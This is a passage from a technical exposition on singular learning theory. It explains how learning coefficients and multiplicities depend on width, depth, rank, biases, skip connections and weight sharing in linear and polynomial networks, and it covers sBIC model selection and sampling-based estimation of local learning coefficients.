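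As in the one-slope models, the learning coefficients differ because the architectures induce different priors on functions. When the entries of A and B are random, the product BA is close to a low-rank matrix more often than a matrix with independent random entries is. Averaged over a ball of radius δ around the zero map, the density of BA grows like δ^(−2) log(1/δ) as δ shrinks. Near a map of rank 2, only one direction is missing, and it behaves like the product ab, so the density grows like log(1/δ).

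Widening the hidden layer removes the reduction in λ that two layers give. At the zero map, λ rises from 3.5 at H = 3 to 4 at H = 4, and reaches the free matrix's value at H = 5. If A has rank 2 instead of full rank 3, B has to vanish on one direction fewer, which removes three equations. But it also adds the H − 2 equations that an H-by-3 matrix must satisfy to have rank 2. At H = 3 this adds one equation, so the total falls. At H = 5 it adds three, so the total is unchanged and the two-layer case differs from the free matrix only by a logarithm. At H = 6 it adds four, and the zero map takes the fewest equations when A has full rank.

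For maps with N inputs and N outputs and H at least N, λ is below that of the free matrix exactly when H + r is less than 2N − 1. A map of higher rank therefore reaches the free matrix's λ at a smaller width. Extra width also matters for a single slope. The model θ = ab has a logarithm at slope zero, but adding a second hidden unit, so that θ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, removes it, since the formula then gives m = 1.

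For H = 1 and H = 2, the network expresses fewer maps than the free matrix, so comparing their λ values mixes the effect of having fewer maps with the effect of how the weights produce the map. The maps of rank at most H form a set of dimension H(6 − H), which is 5 for H = 1 and 8 for H = 2. At maps of rank exactly H, the network behaves like a regular model of its own set of functions, so λ is half this dimension, which is 2.5 for H = 1 and 4 for H = 2. Only the part of the reduction below this value comes from how the weights produce the map.

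At the zero map, this part is 1 for H = 1, 1.5 for H = 2 and 1 for H = 3. Since it is the same for H = 1 and H = 3, the whole difference between λ = 1.5 at H = 1 and λ = 3.5 at H = 3 comes from the smaller set of functions at H = 1. But if the true map has a higher rank than H, a narrow network's loss gap can't reach zero, and its free energy exceeds that of a wide enough network by an amount that grows in proportion to n.

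### Choosing the rank when λ depends on it

In practice, the analyst doesn't know the rank of the true map and uses the data to choose H. A natural method scores each H by approximating the log probability of the data, with λ log n as the penalty. This is circular because λ depends on the true rank, which the analyst is trying to find. Drton and Plummer (2013) describe this problem and propose a solution in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*.

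The paper's example has five responses (outputs) and three covariates (inputs). The last column shows half the dimension of the set of maps the model can express, which is the usual coefficient of log n in the BIC penalty.

| Rank allowed by the model | True rank 0 | True rank 1 | True rank 2 | True rank 3 | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | – | – | 3.5 |
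| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | – | 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

All these entries agree with the four-case formula, and m is 2 only for the rank-3 model at true rank 0. BIC's penalty is correct on the diagonal, where the model's maximum rank equals the true rank, and too high everywhere else. For example, if the true rank is 1, BIC penalises the rank-3 model by 7.5 log n, while the correct penalty is 5.5 log n. Drton and Plummer see this excess as an explanation for BIC's known tendency to choose ranks that are too small.

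Estimating the map and looking up its λ doesn't solve the problem. A fitted matrix almost always has the full rank its model allows, so this method picks the diagonal entry and reproduces BIC. λ jumps when the rank changes, so an estimate close to the true map can still give the wrong λ.

Drton and Plummer instead average over the possible true ranks. For a model that allows rank i and a true rank j ≤ i, let

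L(i, j) = (maximum likelihood of model i) · (log n)^(m−1) / n^λ

with the λ and m from the table for that pair. This approximates the probability of the data under model i if the true rank is j. The score of model i should be an average of L(i, j) over j, with weights given by the posterior probability of each rank. These probabilities are also unknown, so Drton and Plummer replace them with the scores themselves. With equal prior probabilities for all the ranks, this gives one equation for each model:

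L(i) = [sum over j ≤ i of L(i, j) · L(j)] / [sum over j ≤ i of L(j)]

The smallest model has only one term, so its score is the ordinary BIC score. Each larger model then gives a quadratic equation in L(i) with exactly one positive solution. The logarithm of L(i) is the singular Bayesian information criterion, or sBIC. Drton and Plummer prove that sBIC selects the smallest correct model with probability tending to 1 as n grows, as BIC does. They also prove that, for every correct model, sBIC differs from the log probability of the data only by a bounded term, which is not true of BIC.

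They tested sBIC on simulated data with 10 responses, 15 covariates and a true map of rank 5, whose nonzero singular values were 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. With n = 300, sBIC found rank 5 in the vast majority of 200 simulations, whereas BIC chose rank 3 or 4 in nearly all of them. With n = 1,000, each criterion was wrong only twice.

The formula for λ explains this result. Moving from rank 4 to rank 5 raises the BIC penalty from 42 log n to 50 log n, an increase of about 46 at n = 300. The fifth singular value is 0.4, so including it improves the log likelihood by about n · 0.4²/2 = 24, plus a smaller gain from fitting noise. This is too little to offset the increase in the BIC penalty. If the true rank were 4, however, the rank-5 model would have λ = 45, and the penalty would rise by only 3 log n, or about 17. Because sBIC gives weight to this possibility, it includes the fifth direction.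 At n = 1,000 the log likelihood improves by about 80 and the BIC penalty rises by about 55, so both criteria include it.

BIC fails at n = 300 even though it assumes the correct value, λ = 50, for the rank-5 model at the true map. The map is so close to one of rank 4 that the smaller λ at rank 4 describes the free energy better until n is large enough. A slope of 0.001 in the model θ = a³ has the same effect.

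The main limitation of sBIC is that it requires the value of λ, or at least bounds on it, for every pair of model and true rank. Reduced-rank regression is one of the few models for which all these values are known.

### Theory against sampled values

Watanabe tested the formula on networks with one to six hidden units, using a true map with six inputs, six outputs and rank 3. For each of 100 data sets with n = 500, Watanabe sampled weights from a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to a power β below 1. The average of n·L_n(w) over this posterior is approximately n·L_n(w₀) + λ/β, so comparing the averages at β = 1/log n and β = 1.5/log n gives an estimate of λ that doesn't use the true map.

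λ also affects the generalization error of a Bayesian learner, which predicts new outputs by averaging the model's predictions over the posterior. This error is the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the averaged prediction, and it is approximately λ/n. Watanabe's *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) measured it in an earlier experiment with the same sizes, rank and n, averaging over 25 data sets.

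| Hidden units | λ, theory | λ, sampled average (standard deviation) | Error λ/n, theory | Error, measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 | 13.44 (0.47) | 0.027 | 0.0284 |
| 4 | 15 | 14.69 (0.60) | 0.030 | 0.0308 |
| 5 | 16 | 15.74 (0.66) | 0.032 | 0.0330 |
| 6 | 17 | 16.53 (0.88) | 0.034 | 0.0350 |

Each theoretical value is the sum of two terms. The first is 3 · 9/2 = 13.5, the contribution of a rank-3 map between six inputs and six outputs. The second is the learning coefficient of the zero map with three inputs, three outputs and H − 3 hidden units, as in the three-by-three table. It equals 0, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 for H = 3, 4, 5 and 6.

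The sampled values of λ are close to the theoretical ones. With six hidden units, the network has 72 weights, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 36, and a free six-by-six matrix would have λ = 18. The sampled average of 16.53 is clearly below both. But the sampled averages for four to six hidden units are 0.3 to 0.5 below the theoretical values, which is four to five times the standard error of an average over 100 data sets, so chance can't explain the gap. Watanabe attributes it to terms in the expansion that grow more slowly than log n, including the log log n term when m = 2, as it is here for four and six hidden units.

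The generalization errors also agree with the theory, but they are a weaker test. Their standard deviations across data sets are between 0.007 and 0.009, so each average has a standard error of almost 0.002, about as large as the predicted difference between neighbouring widths.

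## Linear networks of different depths and widths

A linear network with several hidden layers multiplies more than two matrices:

y = W_L ··· W₂W₁x + noise

The depth L is the number of matrices. We write d₀ for the number of inputs, d_L for the number of outputs, and d₁, …, d_(L−1) for the widths of the hidden layers. If every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of d₀ and d_L, the network can express every linear map from the inputs to the outputs, whatever its depth. Adding layers that wide doesn't change the set of functions the network can express, so any effect on λ comes from how the weights produce the map.

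### The theorem for any number of layers

Aoyagi found λ for all these networks in 2024 and restated the theorem in the 2025 paper. The calculation for a true map of rank r follows.

1. Subtract r from every width, including the numbers of inputs and outputs. The results are the reduced widths.
2. Choose the relevant layers. Start with the two smallest reduced widths and keep adding the next smallest. Let S be the sum of the chosen reduced widths and ℓ their number minus one. Stop before a layer whose reduced width would exceed S/ℓ, with that layer counted in S and ℓ.
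3. Let M be S/ℓ rounded up to a whole number, and let a = S − (M − 1)ℓ, which lies between 1 and ℓ. (M no longer stands for the number of inputs.)

Then

λ = r(d₀ + d_L − r)/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) + S²/(4ℓ) − Q/4

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1

where Q is the sum of the squares of the relevant reduced widths.

For the zero map in a network with three matrices and all widths equal to 4, the four reduced widths are all 4 and all relevant, so S = 16 and ℓ = 3. Since 16/3 lies between 5 and 6, M = 6 and a = 1. The formula gives λ = 0 + 2/12 + 256/12 − 64/4 = 5.5, with m = 3. The same map has λ = 8 when the network is a single free 4 × 4 matrix.

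The term r(d₀ + d_L − r)/2 is the regular part from the two-layer case. The other terms are the learning coefficient of the zero map in a network with the reduced widths. If r equals the narrowest width, one reduced width is zero, the other terms cancel, and m = 1.

### Half the codimension

The formula is hard to interpret. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi set out to understand it and arrived at the half-codimension rule already used for two layers. They prove the rule by calculating the codimension separately and then comparing the two formulas.

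For the zero map and square d-by-d matrices, we can find the codimension by following the d input directions through the network. All of them must disappear somewhere. Let e_i be the number that disappear at matrix i, so that the e_i add up to d. This requires two things of matrix i:

- It must have rank d − e_i, which takes e_i² equations.
- The e_i directions that it sends to zero must lie among those that the earlier matrices can still produce. If the earlier matrices have already removed s directions, this takes e_i · s equations.

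Adding these up over all the matrices gives

number of equations = ½(d² + e₁² + … + e_L²)

The codimension is the smallest value of this expression over all ways of splitting d into L whole numbers. For d = 4 and L = 3, there are four splits to check, apart from reordering:

| Directions lost at each matrix | Sum of squares | Equations | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 10 | 13 | 6.5 |
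| 2, 2, 0 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 11 | 5.5 |

The minimum is 11 equations, so λ = 5.5, as before. The best split uses 4 + 1 + 1 equations for the rank conditions and 0 + 2 + 3 for the alignment conditions. Losing all four directions at one matrix takes 16 equations, the same number as setting a free matrix to zero. Spreading the losses across matrices takes fewer because the number of rank equations grows with the square of the rank drop.

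When the widths differ, sort the reduced widths as k₀ ≤ k₁ ≤ … ≤ k_L. The quantity to minimise becomes

½(k₀² + e₁² + … + e_L²) + e₁(k₁ − k₀) + … + e_L(k_L − k₀)

where the e_i now add up to k₀. Half the minimum, plus r(d₀ + d_L − r)/2, is λ.

This minimisation also explains M and a. Increasing e_i by one raises the total by k_i − k₀ + e_i + ½. The smallest increase therefore always comes from the layer with the lowest level k_i + e_i, so placing the k₀ units one at a time evens out the levels. The final levels of the ℓ relevant layers other than the narrowest add up to S, so their average is S/ℓ. Because the levels are whole numbers, a of them end at M and the other ℓ − a end at M − 1. A layer whose reduced width is above these levels gets no units, so it has no effect on λ.

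The fibre has as many pieces of smallest codimension as there are ways to choose which a layers end at M. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi know of no simple relation between this number and the multiplicity m. For the zero map with six matrices of width 4, there are 15 such pieces, while m = 9.

Their paper gives the multiplicity as a(ℓ − a), without the added 1. The chain of L single weights shows that the 1 is needed. For that chain, S = L + 1, ℓ = L and a = 1, so a(ℓ − a) = L − 1, but direct integration gave m = L. For a single free weight, the paper's formula would give a pole of order 0, but a pole must have order at least 1.

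### Four-by-four maps

The table gives λ for maps from four inputs to four outputs when every hidden layer also has width 4. Multiplicities above 1 are in parentheses.

| Depth L | Number of weights | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 32 | 6 | 7 (2) | 7.5 | 8 (2) | 8 |
| 3 | 48 | 5.5 (3) | 6.5 | 7.5 (3) | 8 (3) | 8 |
| 4 | 64 | 5 | 6.5 (4) | 7.5 (5) | 8 (4) | 8 |
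| 5 | 80 | 5 (5) | 6.5 (7) | 7.5 (7) | 8 (5) | 8 |

Each entry is the sum of a regular part and the λ of a smaller zero map. The regular parts for ranks 0 to 4 are 0, 3.5, 6, 7.5 and 8. For rank 1, the remaining zero map has width 3 and adds 4.5, 3.5 and 3 at depths 1, 2 and 3. For rank 2, it has width 2 and adds 2 at depth 1 and 1.5 at every greater depth. For rank 3, it is a chain of single weights and adds ½ at any depth.

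At depth 4, the zero map has λ = 5, which is 3 less than for a free matrix, although the network has four times as many weights. With n = 10,000, the smaller λ lowers the free energy by about 28, ignoring bounded terms. For an invertible map, depth changes neither λ nor m.

### Why extra layers stop lowering λ

In the zero-map column, λ stops falling at depth 4. Each e_i is a whole number, so e_i² is at least e_i, and the sum of the squares is at least d. The codimension is therefore at least d(d + 1)/2, which gives

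λ ≥ d(d + 1)/4

The network reaches this floor when no matrix removes more than one direction, which requires at least d matrices. Removing the first direction then takes one equation, removing the second takes two, and so on up to d equations for the last.

The first d matrices can remove every direction, so any further matrix only adds more ways to choose which d matrices remove them. The fibre gains more pieces of the same codimension, and m rises to d(L − d) + 1 while λ stays the same. With d = 1, this is the chain of single weights, where λ is ½ at every depth and m = L.

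For a map of rank r, the remaining zero map has width d − r, so λ reaches its floor at depth d − r or, if r = d, at depth 1. Subtracting the floor from the free matrix's d²/2 gives the largest reduction that depth can produce at this width:

(d − r)(d − r − 1)/4

This is 3, 1.5 and 0.5 for ranks 0, 1 and 2 in the four-by-four case. It is zero for invertible maps and for maps whose rank is one below full.

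In wide networks, the first few added layers give most of the reduction in λ. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that for a fixed depth L and a large width d, the codimension at the zero map is close to (1 + 1/L)d²/2, so λ is close to (1 + 1/L)d²/4. Adding a second matrix gives half of the possible reduction, and no depth can reduce λ below half its value for a free matrix.

Extra layers can have an effect at a given n even when λ stays constant. Each one raises m at the zero map, and the chain of ten single weights showed how much prior mass the logarithms can add at an ordinary tolerance.

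### Only the narrow layers matter

The four-by-four table depends on every hidden layer being as narrow as the input and output. Widening the hidden layers removes the benefit of depth, as the values for the zero map show:

| Width of every hidden layer | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 or more | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With hidden layers of width 7, a network of any depth has the same λ at the zero map as a free matrix because, as with two layers, a wider matrix must satisfy more equations to lose rank. At width 9, the input and output are the only relevant layers, so m is 1 as well.

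The effect of adding a single hidden layer depends on its width. The three-matrix network of width 4 has λ = 5.5 and m = 3 at the zero map. Adding a layer of width 4 lowers λ to 5, while a layer of width 5 leaves λ at 5.5 and raises m to 4. A layer of width 6 or more changes neither, although it adds at least 32 weights.

The learning coefficient λ doesn't depend on the order of the hidden widths. For the zero map, the input and output widths can also be swapped with hidden ones, as in the two-layer formula. Such a swap can change the fibre, which has three pieces for widths 2, 2, 3 and two for widths 2, 3, 2. But the largest pieces have codimension 4 in both networks, so λ = 2 for both. For a map of higher rank, the regular part depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs, so only the hidden widths can be reordered without changing λ.

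Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call this invariance surprising because reordering changes the number of weights and the shape of the fibre. They prove it with tools from algebraic topology and know of no elementary proof.

### Biases

Layers usually add a constant vector, called a bias, to their output. The network then computes Cx + c, where C is the product of the matrices and c combines all the biases. Aoyagi proves that adding biases raises λ by half the number of outputs and leaves m unchanged if the inputs have a positive density.

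The last layer's bias is an additive term in c, so we can replace it with c as a coordinate. The loss gap then behaves like the squared error in C plus the squared error in c. These two parts depend on separate parameters, so their learning coefficients add, and c contributes ½ for each output. The biases of the earlier layers no longer appear in the loss gap, so they contribute nothing.

Every entry in the four-by-four table therefore rises by 2, so the differences between depths stay the same. The network with four matrices gains 16 bias weights and the single matrix gains 4, but λ rises by the same amount in both.

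### Skip connections

Many modern networks add the input of each layer back to its output, which is called a skip connection. A linear network of constant width d with skip connections computes

y = (I + W_L) ··· (I + W₁)x + noise

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose that the weights are small, with every entry of every W_i below 1/d in absolute value. Then each W_i shortens every vector, so each factor I + W_i is invertible. Let P be the product of all the factors.

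If we hold W₂, …, W_L fixed, P determines W₁ and W₁ determines P, smoothly in both directions. We can therefore use P in place of W₁ as a coordinate. As Lau and colleagues prove, such a change does not affect λ. In the new coordinates, the loss gap behaves like the sum of the squared entries of P − C₀, where C₀ is the true map, and W₂, …, W_L don't appear. It is a sum of d² squares, so

λ = d²/2 and m = 1

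for every map that the network can reach from inside the allowed region, at every depth. For d = 4, λ is always 8.

A product of invertible matrices is invertible, so the residual network cannot represent low-rank maps, and the reduction for those maps disappears. At the invertible maps that remain, the plain network also has λ = 8. The restriction to small weights is necessary. If the W_i can take any value, I + W_i can be any matrix, so the skip connection only shifts the weights by a constant and all the values in the four-by-four table apply again.

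The same change of coordinates works near some settings of a plain network. If all the matrices except one are invertible, P can replace the remaining one as a coordinate, and the local learning coefficient is d²/2. For the zero map at width 4 and depth 4, the local coefficient is 8 when one matrix is zero and the other three are invertible, while the smallest value on the fibre is 5. Only settings with at least two singular matrices can have a value below 8.

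### Estimating the local coefficient by sampling

Deep linear networks also provide a test for numerical methods of finding λ. Measuring one direction at a time can give the wrong λ. In a chain of L single weights, moving all the weights away from zero at the same rate t gives K = t^(2L), which on its own would suggest λ = 1/(2L) instead of the correct value, ½. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) describes a method that recovers the correct value by grouping such measurements. But the method doesn't recover Aoyagi's values for wide linear networks, because the pieces of the fibre cross in directions that mix many weights.

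Lau and colleagues instead estimate the local coefficient at a setting w* by sampling weights around it. Their estimator is

λ̂(w*) = nβ · (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

where the average is over weights drawn with probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

The γ term keeps the samples near w*. Since β is below 1, the samples spread out more than they would under the ordinary posterior.

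Watanabe's two-layer experiment used the same relation between the average loss and λ, which follows from the volume rule. If the volume of weights with K < t grows like t^λ, the density of K is proportional to t^(λ−1). Multiplying this density by e^(−nβt) gives a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). The average excess loss is therefore about λ/(nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives λ. The sampler must measure small differences in loss. With a million data points, the average excess loss is about 0.00007 for λ = 5 and about 0.00011 for λ = 8.

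Computing the full loss at each step would be too slow for a large network, so Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which works on a small random batch of the data. Each step moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the batch loss, pulls them towards w* and adds Gaussian noise. The estimate uses the average batch loss after the chain has settled.

The step size is the hardest setting to choose. If it is too small, the chain doesn't spread far enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the chain diverges. Watanabe's theory guarantees that the estimator is asymptotically unbiased for exact sampling in a bounded region, but it doesn't cover the γ term or the random batches, so it is important to check the estimates against known values.

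### How well the estimates match the exact values

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compares estimates of the local learning coefficient with Aoyagi's formula for randomly generated linear networks in six size classes. Lau and colleagues also report this experiment.

| Approximate number of weights | Layers | Widths | Data points | Sampling steps | Networks |
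|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

They drew the true weights from a normal distribution and then, with probability one half, reduced each matrix to a random rank. The outputs had almost no noise. Each chain started at the true weights, and the estimate used only the last tenth of its steps.

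The estimates followed the exact values closely in all six size classes. They remained accurate when the chain started from weights found by ordinary training, as is usual in practice. Some chains diverged and gave no estimate. Furman and Lau tuned the step size once for each class, and their diagnostics indicate that it suited some networks in a class poorly.

The comparison is also imperfect because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest local coefficient on the fibre, while the estimator measures the coefficient at one random setting. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close, but in the four-by-four example the local values for the zero map range from 5 to 8 at depth 4. When the true map has low rank, close agreement with the formula is therefore weaker evidence of the estimator's accuracy than it appears, because the correct value may be higher than the formula's.

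*From Global to Local*, by Hitchcock and Hoogland, removes this problem by calculating the exact local value at each setting. They tested five samplers on networks of constant width. They used networks with up to 100 million weights at settings with the smallest local coefficient, but only up to about 10,000 at arbitrary settings, because calculating the exact value there requires solving a series of integer minimisations.

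SGLD was accurate at the arbitrary settings but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. Many of its chains diverged at the step sizes where its average error on the degenerate settings was close to zero. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight did better over a wider range of settings, though their estimates were too high at the arbitrary settings. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the variant called RMSPropSGLD, partly because its failures are obvious when the step size is too large.

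The divergence occurs because the loss of a linear network with L matrices is a polynomial of degree 2L in the weights, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when L is greater than 1. Earlier theorems show that simple Langevin samplers can diverge under such growth. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling despite these results as an open theoretical problem.

Furman and Lau also followed the estimate during training. The network had five inputs and five outputs, and it learned a map of rank 5 from small initial weights. Training passed through maps of increasing rank, and the estimate rose each time the loss dropped. But if the hidden layers have more than 10 units, the theorem gives λ = 12.5 at every rank, so a rising estimate can't reflect a change in the exact λ. The sampling chains had only 100 steps, so they may not have spread far enough to measure it.

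### Does a falling λ explain why depth helps?

Aoyagi treats λ as a measure of how efficiently a model learns. Since the generalization error is about λ/n, a model with a smaller λ reaches the same accuracy with less data. On this reading, depth helps because it lowers λ.

The reading is correct for low-rank maps and narrow hidden layers. In the four-by-four case, using four matrices instead of one lowers the predicted error by 38% for the zero map, 19% for rank 1 and 6% for rank 2. All these networks express the same maps, so the improvement comes only from the prior that depth induces.

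For maps of rank 3 or 4, the predicted error is the same at every depth. This is also true for maps of every other rank once the hidden layers are wide enough.

Lau and colleagues plot the exact λ of random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and find that it falls with depth, but the function also varies between these networks. They drew each width at random between 100 and 2,000 and the rank at random between zero and the narrowest width. With two hidden layers, the narrowest of the four widths is about 480 on average. With 800 hidden layers, it is close to 100. The deeper networks therefore have lower-rank targets and can express fewer maps, and both lower λ.

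Aoyagi also links the values of λ to double descent, in which test error can fall, rise and then fall again as a model grows. For a fixed linear map, the exact values don't show this pattern. Instead, λ rises with width up to a maximum and falls with depth down to a minimum. For example, for a rank-1 map from four inputs to four outputs, a network with two matrices has λ = 3.5, 5, 6, 7, 7.5 and 8 at hidden widths 1 to 6, and λ stays at 8 for larger widths.

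Depth can still lower the free energy when the true map is invertible but close to a low-rank one. Suppose the true map has singular values 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Until n approaches 10,000, it is barely distinguishable from a map of rank 1, and the free energy grows roughly as 6.5 log n with three or more matrices of width 4, compared with 8 log n for a free matrix. For much larger n, both grow as 8 log n. The deeper network's free energy remains lower because of the slower growth earlier, but its advantage in λ/n disappears.

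## Networks that reuse the same weights in every layer

A network can apply the same weights in every layer, so its number of weights does not grow with depth. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) calculated λ exactly for one such network, with two weights θ₁ and θ₂, in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*.

The two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, determine a 2-by-2 matrix W with rows (θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁²) and (θ₁², θ₂²). The network multiplies its two inputs by W, raises each result to a fixed power q, and alternates these two steps until it has used W a total of L times.

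Each output is a polynomial in the inputs, and all its terms have degree q^(L−1). With q = 2, the network computes linear functions at depth 1, quadratic ones at depth 2 and functions of degree 16 at depth 5. Networks of different depths share only the zero function, so these results compare depths only for that function.

### Reading λ from the exponents

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give an algorithm that finds λ at a point for any polynomial loss gap with two weights and rational coefficients. The depth-1 network illustrates each step.

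The algorithm needs a polynomial, so they first replace K, as Aoyagi does, with the sum of the squared coefficients of the outputs. At depth 1 the coefficients are the entries of W, and the sum is

(θ₁ + θ₂)² + 2θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴

Next, we plot each term θ₁^α θ₂^β as a dot at (α, β), which gives dots at (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 4). We shade everything above and to the right of each dot, then fill in any dents to make the region convex. This region is the Newton polygon, and its lower-left edge here runs from (0, 2) to (2, 0).

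The diagonal α = β enters the polygon at some point (δ, δ), and the candidate value for λ is 1/δ. Here the diagonal enters at (1, 1), so the candidate is 1.

To see where 1/δ comes from, suppose the edge lies on the line aα + bβ = D. If we shrink θ₁ by a factor t^a and θ₂ by a factor t^b, every term on the edge shrinks by t^D and every other term shrinks faster. The region where K < ε therefore has width proportional to ε^(a/D) and height proportional to ε^(b/D), so its area is proportional to ε^((a+b)/D). The diagonal meets the line at δ = D/(a + b), so the exponent (a + b)/D equals 1/δ.

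This argument can fail if the terms on the edge cancel somewhere. At depth 1 they add up to (θ₁ + θ₂)², which is zero along the line θ₂ = −θ₁. The region where K < ε stretches along that line, so it is larger than we assumed in the argument.

The algorithm detects this by writing the edge terms as a polynomial in one variable. With z = θ₂/θ₁, they become a power of θ₁ times (1 + z)², which has z = −1 as a double root. The candidate is correct if no root occurs more than δ times. Here δ = 1, so the candidate is wrong.

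The remedy is to measure distance from the line where the terms cancel. With u = θ₁ + θ₂ in place of θ₂, which doesn't change λ, the polynomial becomes

u² + 2θ₁⁴ + (u − θ₁)⁴ = u² + 3θ₁⁴ + terms above the edge

The edge now runs from (0, 2) to (4, 0), and the diagonal meets it at δ = 4/3. With z = u/θ₁², the edge terms give z² + 3, which has no repeated root, so the candidate λ = 3/4 is now correct.

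### When the shifts never end

Some polynomials need several shifts of the form θ₂ → θ₂ + bθ₁^p. The theorem behind the method goes back to Varchenko in the 1970s. *Log-canonical thresholds in real and complex dimension 2* (2017) gives a self-contained proof that, with two variables, a shift by some power series always gives a correct reading. But the power series can have infinitely many terms, in which case the procedure never finishes.

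For example, K = ((1 − w₁)w₂ − w₁)² is zero on the curve w₂ = w₁ + w₁² + w₁³ + …, and each shift removes one term of this series. The successive candidates for the learning coefficient are 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and so on, which approach the correct value, 1/2, but never reach it.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues solve this problem by proving a limit on the number of shifts. If K has degree d₁ in w₁ and d₂ in w₂, then after shifts up to the power (d₂ + ½)d₁, the remaining repeated root can only come from a factor of K that occurs m times. In that case, λ = 1/m. In the example, the algorithm stops after five shifts and returns λ = 1/2.

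The limit depends on K being a polynomial. *Reading the log canonical threshold of a plane curve singularity* (2024) shows that, over the complex numbers, no algorithm can find the exact fraction for every convergent power series, although the value can be approximated as closely as desired. The restriction to two weights is also hard to remove, because with three or more the change of coordinates may involve fractional powers. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm for the real threshold that avoids a full resolution of singularities.

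### Results at greater depth

The table gives the exact values of λ for the zero function. A dash marks a run that did not finish within an hour.

| Depth L | q = 2 | q = 3 | q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| 3 | 3/28 | 3/52 | 1/28 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 3/160 | – |
| 5 | 3/124 | – | – |

The first row is constant because a network of depth 1 doesn't use the activation. With q = 2, reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the volume of good weights by a factor of 1,000 at depth 1, but only by a factor of about 1.25 at depth 5.

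Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues observe that all the computed values fit

λ = 3(q − 1) / (4(q^L − 1))

They present this as a pattern in the results. The shrinking argument proves it for every depth and every power.

Count each factor of u = θ₁ + θ₂ as degree 2 and each factor of θ₁ as degree 1. Every entry of W then starts at degree 2. This is clear for u and θ₁², and the last entry is θ₂² = (u − θ₁)², which is θ₁² plus terms of higher degree. The outputs of the first layer therefore start at degree 2. Each later layer multiplies the degree by q and adds 2 for the new factor of W, so after L layers the outputs start at degree 2S, where

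S = 1 + q + … + q^(L−1) = (q^L − 1)/(q − 1)

K squares the outputs, so its lowest-degree terms have degree 4S. Scaling u by t² and θ₁ by t multiplies areas by t³ and those terms by t^(4S). This gives λ = 3/(4S), the formula above, with m = 1.

As at depth 1, we have to check that the terms of lowest degree don't cancel away from the origin. Together they are the sum of squared coefficients for a simpler network, whose matrix has rows (u, θ₁²) and (θ₁², θ₁²). There are three cases:

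- If this matrix is invertible, both the matrix and the activation turn a two-dimensional region of inputs into a two-dimensional region of outputs. The network can't be zero everywhere.
- If u = θ₁² and θ₁ is not zero, all the entries are positive, so positive inputs give positive outputs.
- If θ₁ = 0 and u is not zero, the first output is u^S times a power of the first input.

The lowest-degree terms therefore vanish only when u = θ₁ = 0, and the formula holds. The formula also gives the table's missing entries, which are 3/484 for q = 3 at depth 5, 3/340 for q = 4 at depth 4, and 3/1364 for q = 4 at depth 5.

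Near the origin, K at depth L behaves like the S-th power of K at depth 1, so λ is 3/4 divided by S. Similarly, writing a single slope as θ = a^k divides its λ by k.

A similar argument shows that, at any depth, the network computes the zero function only when θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. If W is invertible, the network doesn't compute the zero function. If W is not invertible, then (θ₁ + θ₂)θ₂² = θ₁⁴. In that case, if θ₂ = 0, then θ₁ = 0 too. Otherwise, θ₂² is positive and no entry of W is negative, so positive inputs give a positive second output.

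The fibre is thus a single point with codimension 2, so half the codimension is 1 at every depth, while λ falls towards zero as depth increases. Deep linear networks have no such gap, and *From Global to Local* warns that they therefore don't show the full degeneracy that learning machines can have.

### How much comes from reusing the weights

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest that λ probably falls with depth because the weights repeat. The activation also lowers λ, so the effect of repetition is easiest to see without it. Setting q = 1 removes the activation, and the network computes W^L x. Then S equals L, and the same proof gives λ = 3/(4L). At depths 1 to 5, λ is 0.75, 0.375, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.15.

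A linear network with a separate, free 2-by-2 matrix in each layer has λ = 2 at depth 1 and λ = 1.5, its minimum, at every depth from 2 onwards. That network has four weights per layer, so it differs from the network that reuses its weights in the form of the matrix as well as in weight sharing.

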